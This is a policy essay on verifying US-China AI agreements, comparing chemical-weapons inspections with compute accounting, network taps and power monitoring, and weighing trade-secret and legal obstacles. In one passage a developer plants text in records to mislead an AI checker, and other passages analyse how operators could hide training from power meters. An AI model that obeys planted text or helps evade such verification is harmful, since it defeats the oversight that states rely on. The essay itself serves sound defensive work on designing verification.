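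One way to reduce this risk is to give inspectors wide access to research but not to the commercial side of the business. Plan A does something similar by keeping the data centres that serve customers private. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also treats oversight as only one of three complementary approaches, alongside approaches based on proofs and infrastructure. But a company could move forbidden research into the private data centres, so someone would still have to confirm that those centres were only serving customers, preferably without reading what the customers wrote.

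## The view that computing should be measured and people kept away from secrets

Supporters of a third view want programs and measuring instruments to do most of the checking, with human inspectors in the data centres but not in the research offices. An inspector who reads customers' questions to confirm that a data centre is only serving customers will remember some of them, whereas a program could make the same check and keep nothing. The main reason for preferring programs, given in *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), is that both sides can read a program's code in full and confirm that it stores and transmits only what the job requires, which nobody can do with an inspector's memory.

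### Data centres and research offices

A data centre resembles a chemical plant in most of the ways that matter to an inspector. It is a large building full of expensive equipment with serial numbers, it uses a measurable amount of electricity, and its output normally leaves through a limited number of cables. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that states should attach their rules to chips because chips are physical objects. This makes them easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, because an inspector can count chips and seal the racks that hold them.

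Secrets are also less exposed in a data centre than in a research office. Model weights and customers' files are inside the machines, where an inspector walking between the racks cannot read them. The inspector might learn something from the cabling or cooling, but probably less than from an hour with the engineers. In a research office, secrets are on whiteboards and screens and in conversations, so an observer could hardly do useful work without learning some of them.

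The resemblance has limits. A data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model without visible change in the building. Hidden data centres may also be hard to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 10,000 chips of the Nvidia H100 class draw about 10 megawatts. An electricity company would notice that load, but an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more, and the size of the load does not show which of them run AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking the chips, which come from a few manufacturers, instead of relying on a search for secret buildings.

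### How a check can reveal only its result

Suppose an AI developer declares that it used a group of its machines last month only to answer customers' questions with an approved model. A rival state wants to check this, but the developer does not want the rival to see the questions or the model. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from MIRI, describes how they could proceed. The Oxford report outlines a similar scheme.

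The developer first commits to its data, meaning that it fixes a record it cannot later swap for a more innocent one. Devices called network taps sit on the cables between the machines and the outside world and calculate digital fingerprints of everything that passes. The developer keeps the data, and the taps send the observer only the fingerprints, which do not reveal the data but would expose a substitution. The developer also receives a copy of whatever the taps send and recalculates the fingerprints to confirm that nothing else is leaving the building.

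Weeks or months later, the observer picks some of the fingerprints at random. The developer fails the check if it cannot supply the matching data. The data go into an isolated set of computers that both sides monitor. There, agreed code gives the approved model the customer's question and compares the new answer with the recorded one. If the two match, the record is probably genuine, and further code can test whether the work broke any rule. The observer learns only that the sample passed or, if it did not, which fingerprints belong to the suspicious data.

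The observer does not need to check much of the data. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the observer checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 3,000 checks, an observer has a 95 percent chance of catching a developer that falsified one record in a thousand. The size of the data centre makes almost no difference. An OPCW inspector who is allowed to open five of 20 storerooms has much worse odds, because a chemical plant has few rooms and a data centre produces millions of records.

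Cankaya and the Oxford researchers differ on where to put the isolated computers. Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the states would build and guard together. Cankaya prefers to put the computers inside the developer's site, perhaps in as few as three racks, so that confidential data would never leave it, even in encrypted form. However, each additional site would be another place to guard against leaks.

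The two states would also have to trust the computers. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that even an electron microscope would almost certainly miss. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states can both trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In Cankaya's design, the developer's side, the observer's side and a third party therefore each supply a computer. All three run the same check, and no result comes out unless they agree, so the two sides never have to trust the same chip. The parts that both sides must trust are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

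The same arrangement can protect the observer's secrets, such as the questions in a test of whether a model could help design a biological weapon. The test can run on the model inside a closed computer without either side seeing the other's material. Harack describes a demonstration of this by OpenMined, a non-profit, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The participants inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation.

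### What exists and what people have tested

The Oxford report describes two ways of producing trustworthy fingerprints. One uses confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that lets several parties run a calculation on private data and see only the result. Harack considers it probably good enough for commercial models, but doubts it would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The other uses network taps. Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers could design and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and produce enough to replace a large share of those in use.

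Stock exchanges already use ordinary network taps to record their traffic. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01 percent of what the data centre costs. A tap for a treaty would also have to stop the developer from hiding messages in the timing or addressing details of its traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) have designed a device to do this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

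Two companies were testing verification equipment in 2026, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, was building a pilot system that combines network taps with repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, was running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including the failures.

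Other researchers have tried to recognise training from the electricity that chips use. Training repeats the same step many times, so the power it draws rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for this rhythm and catches most disguised training runs within a day. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a sensor to measure the current flowing into an H200 chip. The recordings include training hidden among declared customer work.

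| Part of the system | State in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and security cameras | Available now | Inspectors need access to the building |
| Confidential computing | In recent Nvidia chips | A powerful state might break it |
| Treaty-grade network taps | Designs and a pilot on one rack | Nobody has proved them against a state that is trying to cheat |
| Jointly trusted computers for checks | Designs | The states must agree on who supplies, guards and powers them |
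| Zero-knowledge proofs, which could replace those computers | Slow: 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens, as Cankaya reports | Cost, and exact agreement with the chips' rounding |
| New monitoring features inside chips | Proposals | Years of design and replacement |

### A compute balance

Observers could also compile an account of computing use, much like the material balance at a chemical plant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version in which the developer registers what its chips did, observers verify the entries, and the developer then tries to show that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a violation.

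Suppose the fictional developer has a data centre with 100,000 chips, and the month has 720 hours. It declares the following:

| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (100,000 chips × 720 hours) | 72.0 million |
| Declared training, including experiments | 30.0 million |
| Use by customers | 31.2 million |
| Idle time and repairs | 9.0 million |
| Unexplained | 1.8 million |

The unexplained part is 2.5 percent of the total. To find out what it could have trained, an observer can multiply the chip time by the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve, as in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Here 1.8 million chip-hours equals 6.48 billion chip-seconds. If each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that, the result is:

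6.48 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

Whether the unexplained chip-hours matter depends on the agreement. A former US rule required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the unexplained hours would have supplied about a fortieth of that. But the MIRI draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the unexplained hours would have been more than enough for one. To rule out such a run, the developer would have to account for more than 99 percent of its chip-hours.

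A small gap each month can also add up, because a developer can save a half-trained model and continue training it later. At this rate, the developer would need a little over three years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in secret. Observers should therefore carry unexplained hours forward from month to month.

Some researchers want AI companies to publish similar accounts. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes regular reports, checked by outside auditors, on how much computing goes to AI research, safety research and customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each company log every job with its chip-hours and purpose. In their example of a slowdown, research into more capable models falls from 66 percent of a company's computing to 20 percent. They concede that their basic method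 is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. In the fictional account, an error of that size would be 4.3 million chip-hours, more than twice the unexplained part, so the observer would have more reason to worry about the declared entries than about the gap.

### What the balance misses

The account would still balance if the developer lied about what its chips were doing. Suppose a tenth of the hours it attributes to customers were really spent on training. Those 3.1 million chip-hours would be enough for about 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but the unexplained part of the account would not change. At a chemical plant, inspectors could detect a similar lie by checking customers' invoices and measuring the solvent in the tanks. The nearest independent evidence in a data centre is the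 electricity meter.

Meter readings are weak evidence of how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out that the energy an operation needs depends on the number format, the values involved and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A dishonest operator can therefore run the declared work with less energy than the observer assumes and use the difference for something else. Using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, they calculated that in the worst case a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work might use a faster format. A schedule they constructed to draw the expected amount of energy could hide at least 41 percent.

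Repeating some of the declared work helps a great deal. With that and the other restrictions they considered, Kimpson and colleagues reduced the share of computing that could be hidden to 5.9 percent. The fictional data centre's chips could perform at most 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a month, so if the result carried over, the developer could still hide about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> of them. That would be reassuring if the limit were 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it is well over a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>.

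The fingerprint checks are better at catching false descriptions. If a tenth of the customer records were false, 30 random checks would have about a 96 percent chance of finding one. But a genuine record may still not show what the work was for. A developer might use an approved model to run hundreds of automated researchers, and the calculations would look much like those for customers. Cankaya considers forbidden work by an approved model the hardest violation to catch, and expects that totals alone will not be enough to detect secret development. Code in the closed computers would have to read the questions and answers and judge their purpose. An AI model could do this, but the developer might plant text in the records to mislead it.

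Better algorithms cause a different problem. The 1.8 million unexplained chip-hours could perform the same number of operations every month, but each operation would achieve more. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate the MIRI researchers cite, then after two years the hidden run would be worth about 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the old methods. The thiodiglycol plant does not have this problem, because chemistry limits how much mustard agent anyone can make from a tonne of solvent. Keeping observers out of research offices also makes the improvement harder to notice, because researchers find the better methods there.

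The account also covers only one site. Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train a model across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. Twenty sites with the same unexplained remainder could together supply 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a month, although little would seem to be missing from each site's account. A state would have to add up the unexplained computing across its rival's whole territory, including any done on chips that had disappeared before reaching a declared building.

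### The reply from supporters of human inspection

People who favour human inspectors can reply that most of this technology is not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably require states to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could reopen once the new tools were ready. The Oxford researchers expect that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years with a serious effort, but a state that feared its rival's next model might not want to wait that long.

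*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also argues that most verification methods need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for them. For example, a chip that proves its own location would need strong protection against tampering, whereas inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Inspectors could also interview staff, who might reveal what the automated researchers were working on or that someone had found a much more efficient training method.

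Some of these substitutes do not require anyone to enter a research office. Training a model across many chips moves far more data between them than answering questions does. Inspectors could therefore check that chips are in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still send text to customers but could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables without seeing any code, and the arrangement would need only minor changes to existing technology.

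Supporters of measurement accept that people must do some of the work. Harack and colleagues note that states can set up human inspections comparatively quickly, but consider them too insecure and unreliable for an agreement to depend on, so they would combine them with technical checks. Cankaya's system also needs guards and inspectors to make sure nobody bypasses the taps. When a check fails, the failure alone may not show whether the developer cheated, the software had a bug or a cosmic ray altered a stored number. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how much more the developer must reveal then, and a person might eventually have to look at the data.

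How soon measurement can replace wider access also depends on what the agreement allows. If it bans new training, the checks only have to confirm that the chips are running approved models. If it allows some training, the checks must also confirm that the training follows the rules, which Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers arguably more demanding. Lui warns against putting most of the effort into the easier task, because the harder checks would make it possible to allow some training. A company would probably accept such an agreement much more readily than a complete ban, but until those checks work, inspectors would have to examine its training more directly.

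## The view that foreign observers would cost too much in trade secrets

Sceptics doubt that any of these arrangements would justify the loss of trade secrets. An agreement might reassure a rival state for a few years, but a company would never recover a secret it lost under that agreement. Chemical companies had similar fears before the CWC took effect, and drug companies have raised them against biological weapons inspections. The chemical companies' fears are the easiest to check, because American officials tested them in trial inspections while states were negotiating the treaty, and the OPCW has since published some figures on breaches.

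### The case against admitting observers

Trade secrets were the American chemical industry's main worry about inspections, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The basic recipes for most bulk chemicals are public, so firms compete on small improvements in yield, purity or cost. A competitor that learns one of these improvements saves the time and money its inventor spent finding it. AI developers are in much the same position, because the general design of language models is public and much of a developer's advantage comes from the details of how it trains them.

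A skilled visitor can learn such details just by looking. In 1969 two photographers circled a DuPont factory in Beaumont, Texas, in a small plane. The factory had no roof yet, and DuPont alleged that a competitor could use the pictures to work out its secret process for making methanol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret's Out* (1999). An unknown third party had ordered the 16 photographs, according to the appeal court's opinion, *E. I. du Pont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (Goldberg, 1970).

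DuPont also objected when a rival hired away Donald Hirsch, an engineer who had worked for it for twelve years. DuPont had spent $15 million developing a process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, and Time reported its claim that Hirsch could not work for a competitor without giving the process away. An observer who had spent months with an AI developer's engineers would have the same problem, even with the best intentions.

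The observer's government may also want a competitor to succeed. The Office of Technology Assessment worried about inspectors from countries where the state owned or favoured the chemical industry, who might be tempted to pass secrets to it. If the United States and China inspected each other's AI companies, the inspectors would work for the rival government. That government could give one company's method to every developer in its own country.

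A company might never find out that its trade secrets were stolen. Often the first sign is a foreign competitor selling a similar product at a price too low to cover the research. Rohm and Haas, a chemical manufacturer in Philadelphia, spent more than five years investigating the theft of a latex paint formula before tracing it to an Australian firm. The company could at least examine the rival paint, which its officials said matched its own "molecule for molecule". An AI developer usually could not make such a comparison, because it could pay to use a rival's model without learning how the rival trained it.

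Even if both sides could inspect, one would still give up more trade secrets than the other. The Office of Technology Assessment thought American chemical companies had the most to lose, because many foreign plants used older and better-known processes. Similarly, if one country's AI developers were well ahead, its observers would learn less abroad than foreign observers would learn from its companies.

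### The engineer at Luling

The best test of these fears took place at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, during the third US trial inspection. The plant had processes for the weedkiller Roundup and the painkiller acetaminophen, according to *Environmental sampling and analysis in support of NTI-3*. In August 1991, the United States reported the results in document CD/1100 to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty.

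The inspection team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know how the Luling plant worked. His task was to learn as many of its secrets as he could, and he examined the equipment and records as an inspector would. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, he deduced enough about the production process in two and a half days to save a competitor significant development time and money.

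The office warns that this may be a worst case. The engineer could concentrate on spying because he had no ordinary inspection duties, and his escorts watched him less closely than they watched the rest of the team. He also worked for Monsanto, so he may have recognized design habits that would have puzzled an outsider. The summary gives no figure for the savings, so it is hard to tell whether "significant" meant weeks or years.

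But a real spy might have learned more than the engineer at Luling, who was a stranger to the plant. An industrial security expert told the office that an inspector intent on spying would arrive with extensive knowledge of the plant and a list of specific questions. A competitor's specialist who had struggled for years with one step of the same process would have known which gauge to look at.

The caveats matter less for some of the AI proposals than for others. Whole-lab inspectors would have no fixed time limit and no constant escort. Their job would be to read code and messages closely, so they could spy while inspecting. An observer who checked serial numbers and network cables under escort would be much more like the ordinary members of the Luling team.

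The second US trial inspection tested keeping sensitive papers in a locked container on site, which the treaty later allowed. The inspectors left with some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential drawings, piping diagrams or descriptions of operating procedures. The container would not have stopped the engineer at Luling from leaving with his findings, because he carried them in his memory.

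### What chemical companies were already losing

Luling shows that an inspector can steal secrets, but the added risk also depends on how easily others can steal them. A survey in 1992, five years before the first OPCW inspection, asked American companies about theft of their confidential information. A committee of the American Society for Industrial Security sponsored it. The Office of Technology Assessment reports the answers from 11 chemical companies:

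| Question | Chemical companies | All companies in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an attempt to take secrets | 8 of 11 (73 percent) | 49 percent |
| Incidents involving current or former employees | 37 percent | 58 percent |
| Incidents involving foreign firms or governments | 35 percent | Not given |

The eight companies described 21 incidents. They gave the cost of only six, which totaled $86.25 million, an average of about $14 million each. Thieves most often took customer lists, prices and details of manufacturing processes.

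The sample is too weak to support precise conclusions. The organisers sent the questionnaire to 5,000 companies and received 246 replies, a response rate of about 5 percent. Companies that had suffered a theft were probably more likely to answer. Even if the 11 chemical companies had been a random sample, the true share of chemical companies reporting attempts could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 94 percent. Nobody explained how the companies had calculated their losses.

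The survey suggests that chemical secrets were not safe even before inspectors came. Companies also lost information through their own regulators. A study for the Chemical Manufacturers Association found that many firms obtained competitors' compliance reports by having law firms or consultants request them anonymously. According to the study, a trained engineer could reconstruct a process by combining facts from these reports that were harmless individually. An AI developer would face the same risk from its declarations, even if no observer ever visited.

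### The OPCW's record

The OPCW publishes some figures on breaches of confidentiality, but few details. In its annual report for 2023, the OPCW (2024) counted 26 breaches. Member states' mistakes in handling confidential information accounted for 25 of them, and the OPCW judged that none of these mistakes had a high impact. It did not explain the remaining breach or say whether any of the 26 involved a company's data. The OPCW (2025) reported that states' mistakes fell to 10 in 2024, after it trained officials from the National Authorities.

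A government official could expose a company's trade secrets by mistake, simply by emailing a declaration. The OPCW asks states not to send it confidential papers by email, post, courier or ordinary fax, because it cannot guarantee that nobody will read them on the way. A company that worries mainly about dishonest inspectors may therefore be overlooking the risk of carelessness in its own government.

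The Confidentiality Commission had existed since 1997, but by May 2016 no government had asked it to settle a dispute (OPCW, 2016). In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Melono (2024), then the OPCW's deputy director-general, described its members practising conciliation and arbitration on an invented case and spoke of what the commission would do "if called upon". It had probably still never handled a real dispute, though she did not say so directly.

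A lack of disputes is weak evidence that nobody has leaked anything, because companies cannot take cases to the commission and a government may prefer to complain in private. The treaty requires the Director-General to report to member states every year on how the OPCW handles confidential information, but those reports can cover only leaks that somebody noticed. None of the records described here mentions an inspector passing a company's secrets to a competitor, but undetected leaks would not appear in them either.

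Two better-known security incidents at the OPCW did not involve chemical companies. In April 2018, the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers after catching them near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its Wi-Fi network. In May 2019, an internal engineering assessment from the OPCW's investigation of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, appeared on the website of a group called the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes the inquiry that followed.

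Both incidents suggest that an international inspectorate attracts people who want its files, though neither shows how well inspectors keep a factory's secrets. In 2023 the OPCW detected more than 3,600 attempts to hack its accounts and more than 4,500 phishing emails. An intruder got into its main building in December 2021, and three years later the OPCW still needed 6 million euros of work on gates, fences and alarms to meet the United Nations' minimum security standards. An inspectorate that stored AI developers' code would be a more tempting target, so the locked container from the second US trial may be a better model than a central archive in The Hague.

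### Whether bribing an insider is easier

Supporters of inspections argue that a government wanting a company's secrets would not use an inspector to get them. It would have to place a corrupt inspector on the team visiting the right plant, and that inspector would need to know what to look for and find it during a short, escorted visit. Discovery would cause a serious scandal. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that hiring, bribing or blackmailing a current or former employee would almost certainly be easier and cheaper.

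Later criminal cases show how cheap it can be to get trade secrets through insiders. A former Dow scientist named Liou bribed an employee at a plant in Plaquemine with $50,000 in cash for a process manual and other papers, according to Chemical Processing, a trade magazine. *DuPont industrial espionage case ends with convictions* (O'Halloran, 2014) reports that a businessman and a former DuPont engineer stole secrets of DuPont's titanium dioxide process, which went to a Chinese chemical company. DuPont had tried to protect the same product when its rival hired Hirsch.

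Some insiders take files with them when they leave a company. In June 2017, a Monsanto employee, Xiang, bought a one-way ticket to China the day after leaving the company. Federal officials stopped Xiang at the airport and seized copies of a proprietary program called the Nutrient Optimizer, according to the US Department of Justice. *Scientist admits to Monsanto trade secret espionage* (Baldwin, 2022) reports that Xiang later pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets for the Chinese government.

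These cases cannot prove that insiders are the more common route, because prosecutors can find a bribe or a copied file much more easily than a conversation between an inspector and an old colleague. In the 1992 survey, most of the chemical industry's incidents did not involve employees, and chemical companies were unusually likely to report intercepted communications and electronic surveillance.

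The reply also assumes that someone has to corrupt the inspector. This is reasonable for the OPCW, whose staff may not take instructions from any government, but much less convincing if a rival state sends its own officials to an AI company. Their government could order them to memorize what they saw, and if they had OPCW-style immunity, the host country could do little more than send them home. An employee takes a greater risk, since each espionage charge in the Monsanto case carried up to 15 years in prison.

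A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 300 employees know a developer's most valuable methods, and each has a 0.1 percent chance a year of passing them to a rival. If the employees act independently, the chance of at least one leak in a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>300</sup> ≈ 26 percent

Adding ten observers as trustworthy as the employees would raise this to about 27 percent. But if each observer has a 20 percent chance of leaking because the rival government has asked for the secrets, the total rises to about 92 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the insider argument holds for a few independent inspectors but not for a rival's agents.

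The sending state might not use a trade secret its officials had seen if it valued the agreement more than the secret. If it adopted an unusual method soon after they had seen that method, the host government would be suspicious and could end the visits. This would deter careless spying, but not a government willing to wait until the agreement ended.

Foreign inspectors do not always put trade secrets at risk. In the early 1990s, a few American drug companies that sold sterile medicines in Britain admitted inspectors from the British Medicines Control Agency, which needed a company's permission before releasing any information. However, Britain was an ally, and the companies had chosen to sell there.

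Even an honest international inspector may have divided loyalties, because people who understand a chemical process well enough to inspect it have often worked in the industry and may want to return. The Office of Technology Assessment describes two proposed remedies: banning inspectors from returning to industry for at least five years, and recruiting people with no industry background and training them from scratch. The second would suit AI observers who count chips and follow cables, but training a novice to read a leading developer's code and recognize a forbidden experiment would be much harder.

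### AI developers' own exposure in 2026

Observers would add little to the risk if AI companies' secrets were already easy to steal, and two incidents in 2026 suggest that some are. On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026). OpenAI found no sign that anyone had gained access to its model weights. Ifeng reported in November 2026 that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

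If the accusation is true, it supports the reply about insiders, because an employee can enter rooms that an escorted observer would never see. It would also show that a listener could learn valuable secrets without access to files, because executives discuss future models, chip orders and research results.

In the other case, the attackers did not need to enter the building. Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026). The company said the intruders had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with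 its models, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk.

The Cathedral intrusion helps both sides of the argument. A foreign intelligence service has more time and money than a startup and could presumably get at least as far, which weakens the objection to observers who would see only business records and hardware. But the intruders did not reach the code or weights, and inspectors with wide access would read the code every day. The intrusion therefore does not support Choussat and Khoja's claim that a determined state could get the secrets anyway.

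### What a visitor could remember

How much an observer could take depends on the size of the secret. The table uses a fictional developer whose model has a trillion weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens of text.

| Secret | Rough size | What a visitor would need |
|---|---|---|
| The idea behind a better training method | A few sentences | Memory |
| The date and size of the next training run | One sentence | Memory |
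| An experiment that failed | A few sentences | Memory |
| Training settings and the mix of data sources | A few pages of numbers | A notebook or camera; memory for the most important figures |
| Program code | Many thousands of pages | A copy, though an expert could remember how the main parts work |
| Training text | About 40 terabytes | A bulk copy |
| Model weights | 1 to 2 terabytes | A bulk copy |

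An observer could not memorize a model's weights, because learning a thousand a day would take almost three million years. But copying them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take between one and two days, and they would fit on a pocket-sized drive. A company can therefore protect its weights from observers by keeping storage devices out, preventing observers from connecting to its machines, and limiting how much data can leave the building.

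These precautions would not protect ideas, including the knowledge that an experiment failed, which a developer may not think of as a secret. A competitor that learned that a promising method had failed in a very large test could avoid paying for the same test, much as the engineer at Luling could have saved a competitor development work.

Notes and photographs are easier to control than memory, but an AI agreement would have to change the OPCW's rules. OPCW inspectors may keep their notebooks private, and the team at the second US trial took sketches away. An AI agreement could require observers to write on paper that stays at the site, or let a third party read their notes before they leave. The host might then learn what the observers suspected, so the observers would probably want a third party that both governments trusted.

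The longer observers stay, the more trade secrets they can memorize. An observer who remembered one useful page a day and wrote it down each evening would have about 250 pages after a working year. Those pages could be enough to describe a developer's main methods, although they would contain almost none of its code and no usable part of its weights. Rotating observers between companies would shorten each stay, but would also let observers take one developer's ideas to a competitor.

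An observer could also remember how a company guards data too large to memorize, such as model weights. The location of the machines that store the weights, the names of the people who can unlock them, and the hours when nobody is watching would fit on one page, which someone else could use to plan how to copy the weights.

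## Whether a government can bind a company it does not own

An AI developer that expected foreign observers to take its secrets would probably refuse them entry. A government that had promised another state access would then need the legal power to make the company admit them. The United States has this power over chemical plants, although Congress attached limits that would matter much more at an AI company. No American statute appears to give foreign or international observers a similar right to enter an AI developer's facilities.

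### From the treaty to the plant gate

Congress turned the CWC into domestic law with the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. A 1999 executive order, printed alongside the Act in *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* of the U.S. Code, made the State Department the National Authority. The order also directed the Commerce Department to write rules for industry and allowed Commerce to obtain and carry out warrants.

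When the OPCW announces a routine inspection, the government has six hours to notify the company, or longer if it cannot meet that deadline. Officials then ask the owner for consent. The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason", and a facility agreement cannot remove this right. If the owner refuses, officials ask a federal judge for an administrative warrant, a court order that allows a regulatory inspection without evidence of a crime. The judge normally hears only the government's side. Officials must swear, among other things, that the OPCW chose the site under the treaty's rules and that the inspection will stay within the treaty's limits. If their sworn statement covers everything the Act requires, the judge must issue the warrant promptly.

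Withholding consent is therefore legal, but blocking an inspection that the Act has authorised is not. The 1998 text sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each day of obstruction, and a criminal court can add a fine and up to a year in prison. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $25,000 about every 12 seconds. An AI statute would need much larger fines, although executives might take the prison term seriously.

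Britain requires fewer steps than the United States to authorise an inspection. Under its Chemical Weapons Act 1996, a minister authorises the inspection without going to a judge. The inspectors then have the treaty's rights of entry, and police officers may use reasonable force to help them. British courts can declare that an Act of Parliament violates human rights, including the right to property, but they cannot strike it down. A British promise to admit observers would therefore face fewer legal obstacles than an American one.

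American courts may also read such a statute narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a former friend's door handle, car and mailbox. Prosecutors had charged her under the 1998 Act, but the court found no clear sign that Congress meant it to cover ordinary local crimes. Congress would have to state plainly what observers could see at an AI developer, or a judge might decide that the law gave them little access.

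### What Congress held back

The Act protects companies in several ways that the treaty does not require. An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, presumably to watch for spying. Officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies cannot accompany the team, so a company can admit inspectors without also admitting its usual regulators. The President can reject an inspector who might threaten the country's "economic well-being", and no court can review the decision.

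Chemical weapons inspectors may not examine pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the treaty requires it. This limit barely hinders them at a thiodiglycol plant, where they mainly need production and shipment records. At an AI developer, research data would include the experiments that supporters of wide access most want to see, so an AI statute that copied this clause would rule out the kind of inspection they want.

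The Act also forbids sending samples from an inspection in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The treaty allows off-site analysis at laboratories the OPCW has approved. Some of these are in the United States, so the samples could still be tested, but other states would have to trust a laboratory in the country under suspicion. A similar rule for AI would keep copies of code and logs in the United States. Companies would welcome that, but the observers would have to analyse the data on computers that their own government might not trust.

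The legal standard is higher for challenge inspections. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. The accusing state may not want to show its evidence to an American judge if it came from spies or intercepted messages. The treaty makes some allowance for constitutional limits on searches, but a judge could still keep inspectors out even if both governments wanted to let them in.

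### The President's power to refuse

The Act lets the President refuse any inspection in the country if the President decides that it might endanger national security. The refusal must be consistent with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, but the Act does not require the President to offer the inspectors anything in exchange.

The treaty contains no such exception. If a President used the clause to block a challenge inspection, the refusal would be legal under US law but would still break the treaty, because a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach. Other members could pass similar laws and refuse inspections too.

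A President would struggle to explain how a visit to most chemical plants threatened national security, but would find it much easier for a visit to an AI developer. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic took its two newest models offline in June 2026 because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. A government that considers it dangerous for foreigners even to use a model could easily object to foreign observers sitting beside the people who train it. The same clause in an AI statute could therefore cover almost any visit, and export rules might separately require a licence before an observer saw controlled technology.

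The clause also makes a refusal harder to interpret. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the United States is cheating, and expects a cheating government to refuse every inspection. If an honest government would refuse only 2 percent of the time, a refusal raises the rival's estimate to about 85 percent. If an honest government would refuse 20 percent of the time because it has so many secrets to protect, the estimate rises to only about 36 percent. A government that often invoked the exception for good reasons would therefore make it easier for a later government to use it to hide cheating.

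An AI statute could narrow this power. For example, it could let the President close a particular room to observers but not a whole company, and require substitute evidence about whatever was in the room, as the CWC's managed access rules do. Congress might still insist on a full right of refusal, since it demanded one for chemical plants, where the stakes were lower.

### Searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho had turned away a workplace safety inspector who came without a warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the firm but made warrants easy to get. Officials did not need evidence of a violation if they could show that they had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

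The 1998 Act follows this approach closely, so officials must explain to the judge how the OPCW selected the plant. A yearly visit to an AI data centre could probably meet the same test. Random selection would mean little with so few leading developers, but a rule covering every company above a computing threshold would be just as neutral.

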